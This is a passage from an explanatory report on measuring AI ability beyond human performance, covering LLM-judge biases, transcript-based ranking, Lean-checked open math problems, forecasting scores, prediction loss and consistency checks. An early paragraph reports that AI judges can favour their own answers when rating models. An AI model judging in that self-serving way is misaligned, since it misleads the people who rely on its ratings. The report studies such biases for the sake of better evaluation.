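Writing style is one source of consistent error. Li and colleagues studied JEV, a cheap judge that returns a verdict without written reasoning. Its accuracy was 85.4% when both answers had the same style and 76.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. On general answers with no source to check them against, none of three judges did much better than chance at spotting false claims. They agreed with human labels 54% to 56% of the time, though their average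 confidence was above 90%.

Correcting for style can make rankings worse, because longer answers are sometimes better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that adjusting for length improved rankings on a data set where length was unrelated to quality. On another, where the reference ranking favoured detail, the method recovered 58% of the top two answers without the adjustment and 52% with it.

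Using the strongest available model as the judge reduces many of these errors. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that larger models are generally better at both answering questions and judging answers, and that the order of the answers affects capable models less. But AI judges can favour their own answers, and the strongest judge is usually one of the models being rated.

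A weaker judge may still be able to rank stronger models if it can see how they worked. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether saturated benchmarks still contain useful information. An AI judge compared pairs of transcripts, the full records of how models solved a task, and saw only tasks that the models had solved correctly. The researchers used earlier models of known ability to convert the judge's verdicts into predictions of how 16 newer models would do on harder tasks. The predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that every new model was as good as the average earlier one. The error did not grow as the new models pulled further ahead.

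The method failed when models began to work differently. Judges from late 2024 greatly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025. The average squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three others released in the same period. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the larger error, though with so few models this could be chance. The researchers discovered the failure only because they also had the models' results on harder tasks with known answers.

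## Measures whose limit is not set by human performance

An answer key contains only what its authors know, and a judge can miss the better of two answers. Evaluators can avoid both problems if the score depends on something other than human knowledge, such as a program that checks proofs, an event that hasn't happened yet, or the next word of a text the model has never seen. A model can keep improving on such measures after passing every human expert. However, these measures differ in how well they rank models, and most cover only one field.

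### Unsolved problems with checkable answers

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. Mathematicians can similarly check a proof by writing it for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but the statement is often short. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page paper by an OpenAI model on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, with a formal statement that takes nine lines.

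On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to two long-standing problems in optimisation. One is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polyhedra (shapes with flat faces) in any number of dimensions. It is about how many edges a route between two corners needs. On a cube, three edges are always enough. Hirsch asked whether a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions ever needs more than n − d edges, which for the cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos showed in 2010 that some do, using a polyhedron that needs 5% more, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

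Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, is always large enough. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that did not settle the question. OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial is large enough, and the proof passed a check in Lean.

The other problem concerns linear programming, which means finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. Earlier algorithms ran in a reasonable time, but they took more arithmetic steps when the data had more digits. OpenAI's model found an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on the number of digits.

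One solved problem is enough to prove that a system can do something no person had managed, but a few are a poor basis for ranking models. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give five reasons, four of them from a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao:

- Developers announce their successes and not their failures.
- They often don't disclose the cost or the number of attempts.
- Mathematicians may have guided the model.
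- Part of the solution may already have been in the literature.
- Different models rarely attempt the same problems.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Human guidance matters in interpreting this result, because the proof itself does not show how much Alpöge and the models each contributed.

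For one large release, we know roughly how many problems the model attempted. Leech and colleagues report that in October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 it had given a model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the whole list. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The 6% is lower because the two lists of problems differ, not because the model had become worse at mathematics, so comparing the two rates is little help in measuring progress.

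Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark that fixes the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 problems, for their interest and difficulty, from 652 posed or studied by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each model works without human help, has a budget of $300 per problem and must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. This design answers every objection listed except the one about earlier literature.

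GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. This does not show that GPT-6 Astra is better than any one of the others. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, one of them would solve both half the time.

Problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published separate today's models much better. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten such problems in October.

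| | FrontierMath Erdős | First Proof, third batch |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 68, all unsolved | 10, with known solutions of up to 12 pages |
| Grading | Lean | 30 expert reviewers |
| Solved by GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 7 |
| Best system | 2 | 9 |
| Worst system | 0 | 0 |

The gap between nine problems solved and none is far too large to be chance, but the gap between nine and seven could be. The second gap also doesn't reflect two different models, because the winning system, ProofCouncil, is a program that itself uses GPT-6 Astra. ProofCouncil spent $1,888 on the test, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. The test is still limited by human performance, since a person had to solve the problems first, and each has now been solved by at least one system.

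Evaluators also don't know how hard unsolved problems are. If everyone has failed at a problem, an item response model can only place its difficulty well above everyone's ability. A difficulty 10 units above the best AI model's ability fits the data about as well as one 20 units above. How long a problem has been open is a poor measure of difficulty, because it also depends on how many people have tried to solve it and whether they tried the right approach.

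Experts' guesses can be badly wrong. Huiberts writes that before the Hirsch result, specialists disagreed even about whether the conjecture was true, and most would not have bet either way. The zeta function paper ruled out zeros in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis predicts there are none. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the hypothesis. A model proved the weaker result first, in the autumn, and the proof of the hypothesis took several more weeks.

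If the next model solves six of the 68 Erdős problems, we will know that it is better at them than GPT-6 Astra, which solved two, but not by how much. The other four might be only slightly harder than those two. Each published solution also leaves fewer problems for testing later models, because those models may learn the proof in training.

This kind of test measures only mathematics, one of the skills in which models' performance differs most from their general ability. In fields such as biology, checking an answer to an open question may take months of experiments, so a similar benchmark would be much slower and more expensive.

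### Predictions scored against events

A forecast needs no expert to grade it once the event has happened. Evaluators often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If the true chance is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is

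q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, where lower is better. A forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22 and a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30, so forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe.

The best possible score is q(1 − q), which depends on how unpredictable the event is, not on how well people forecast. Nobody knows q for most real events, so forecasters can't tell how close they are to the limit. Unpredictability also makes differences in skill harder to detect. In this example, the forecaster who says 60% is off by ten percentage points but scores only 0.01 worse per question on average. It would take about 320 independent questions for the expected gap to be as large as its 95% margin of error.

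Weather forecasting is the clearest case of AI outperforming experts on such a measure. Forecasters score a hurricane track forecast by the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. In September 2026, Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's model had beaten the official track forecasts by up to 30% at five days ahead in the season up to 6 September. At 30%, a 200-mile error in the official forecast would correspond to a 140-mile error by the model. The model's forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones.

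Part of a hurricane season is a small sample. Forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors, so hundreds of forecasts for ten storms are closer to ten independent tests than to hundreds. The result also comes from a model built for weather, so it is not evidence about whether AI systems that forecast well can do other things. A language model answering questions on politics, sport and economics needs broader knowledge, so its forecasting score would be a better guide to general ability.

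The main difficulty with such a test is that it takes so long. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) note in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that evaluators must wait for the events before they can check the accuracy of a new model's forecasts. By the time a one-year question has an answer, developers have usually released several better models. Evaluators can ask about past events instead, but the model may have read about the outcome during training or find it with a search engine.

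### How well a model predicts unseen text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its prediction loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually follow (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The higher those probabilities are, the lower the loss.

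Suppose a text begins "I really like" and continues "dark chocolate", with each word a single token. The model gives "dark" a probability of 12.5% and then, having seen "dark", gives "chocolate" 50%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.08 and 0.69, and the loss is their average, 1.39. A better model might give the words 25% and 80%, for a loss of 0.80. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The weaker model's perplexity is 4, which means it is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

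No person has to know the correct next token, because the text contains it. The measure also has no fixed list of tasks that models can finish. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes it as a common measure for AI developers and reports OpenAI's own results for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives some of the figures. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the correct next token.

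| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss in OpenAI's data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

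Whether the new rate will last depends on what caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the rate should fall again once OpenAI has caught up. gw does not claim to have shown this, but it fits the timing, and data from a single company can't rule it out. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time.

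The measurements may account for some of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but reports concerns that the code sample is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. If a model divides the same text into 95 tokens instead of 100 and predicts the whole text equally well, its loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. Longer tokens could therefore have hidden some progress before 2026. Measuring loss per character would avoid this.

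### What a lower loss says about ability

Loss is a better guide to what a model has learned in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, than to what it can do after all its training. Kaplan says researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write working code. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone tracking only loss would have missed most of the progress in those years.

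Even within pretraining, the same fall in loss can reflect different changes in ability. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 tokens in a program depend on seeing how to fix a subtle bug. If a new model raises the probability of those ten from 1% to 50% and predicts the rest as before, its average loss falls by 0.039. The loss would fall by the same amount if the model instead multiplied the probability of every token by 1.04, for example from 50% to 52%, though it might be no better at fixing the bug. So it is not surprising that, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

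The lowest possible loss is also unknown, because some text is unpredictable. If a writer is equally likely to choose "tea" or "coffee", no model can have an average loss below 0.69 on that word. Judging how far models have come on OpenAI's code depends on the minimum average loss for that code, which nobody knows. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 covered 59% of the possible improvement since GPT-3.5 if the minimum is 0.6, but only 33% if it is 0.3.

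Prediction loss can in principle measure very general ability, because predicting a broad collection of text takes knowledge of nearly every subject. OpenAI's published figures are narrower because they measure loss only on the company's own code. A developer could lower this loss by training on more code, without making the model better at law or medicine. Patel and Han (2026) faced a related problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They had trained their models on different data, so they compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of their loss on one fixed dataset.

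Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because they differ in training data and in how they split text into tokens. The most useful comparison is between successive models from one developer, on several kinds of text. That would show whether prediction is improving everywhere or mainly in the fields the developer has chosen to focus on.

### Looking for contradictions

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, and no later event or computation will reveal it. An evaluator can still ask a model related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since a team can't win the tournament without doing so. If it says 40%, at least one of the two forecasts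 is wrong by five percentage points or more, whatever the true chances are.

We can also express a contradiction as a sum of money. If a model gives each of the two teams in a final a 60% chance of winning, a bettor can sell it a 60-cent ticket on each team that pays $1 if that team wins. The bettor collects $1.20, pays out $1 whichever team wins, and keeps 20 cents.

Fluri and colleagues tested the idea on the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They compared its ratings of positions that should have the same value. For example, if a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it. Swapping the two players' pieces should not change the rating either, nor should rotating or reflecting the board in positions without pawns or castling.

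| Check | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the players' pieces | 400,000 | 0.07% | less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed checkmate. A novice can see that the two estimates conflict, even though no human could match the engine's play.

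Testing on random positions understates how often someone looking for such errors can find them. Fluri and colleagues used a search program that kept and varied the positions with the largest contradictions, and found up to nine times as many failures as with random positions. Because the failure rate depends on the search method, much as a chess rating depends on the opponents, evaluators should report both.

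The language models of the time did much worse. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 predicted that sporting records would improve and then worsen, which is impossible for a record. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail after the researchers added crimes to the defendant's history.

In chess, stronger play went with fewer contradictions. When Leela searched eight times as many positions per move, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But consistency alone can't rank models, because an engine that rated every position at 0 would pass every check in the table, and a forecaster who gives the same wrong probability every time can be just as consistent.

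Unlike the chess checks, the rules of probability apply to forecasts on any subject, so an evaluator could use them to compare a model's reliability across many fields, including those where no human can judge its answers. Such a test would find errors that a high average score hides, but it would not show how hard a problem the model can solve.
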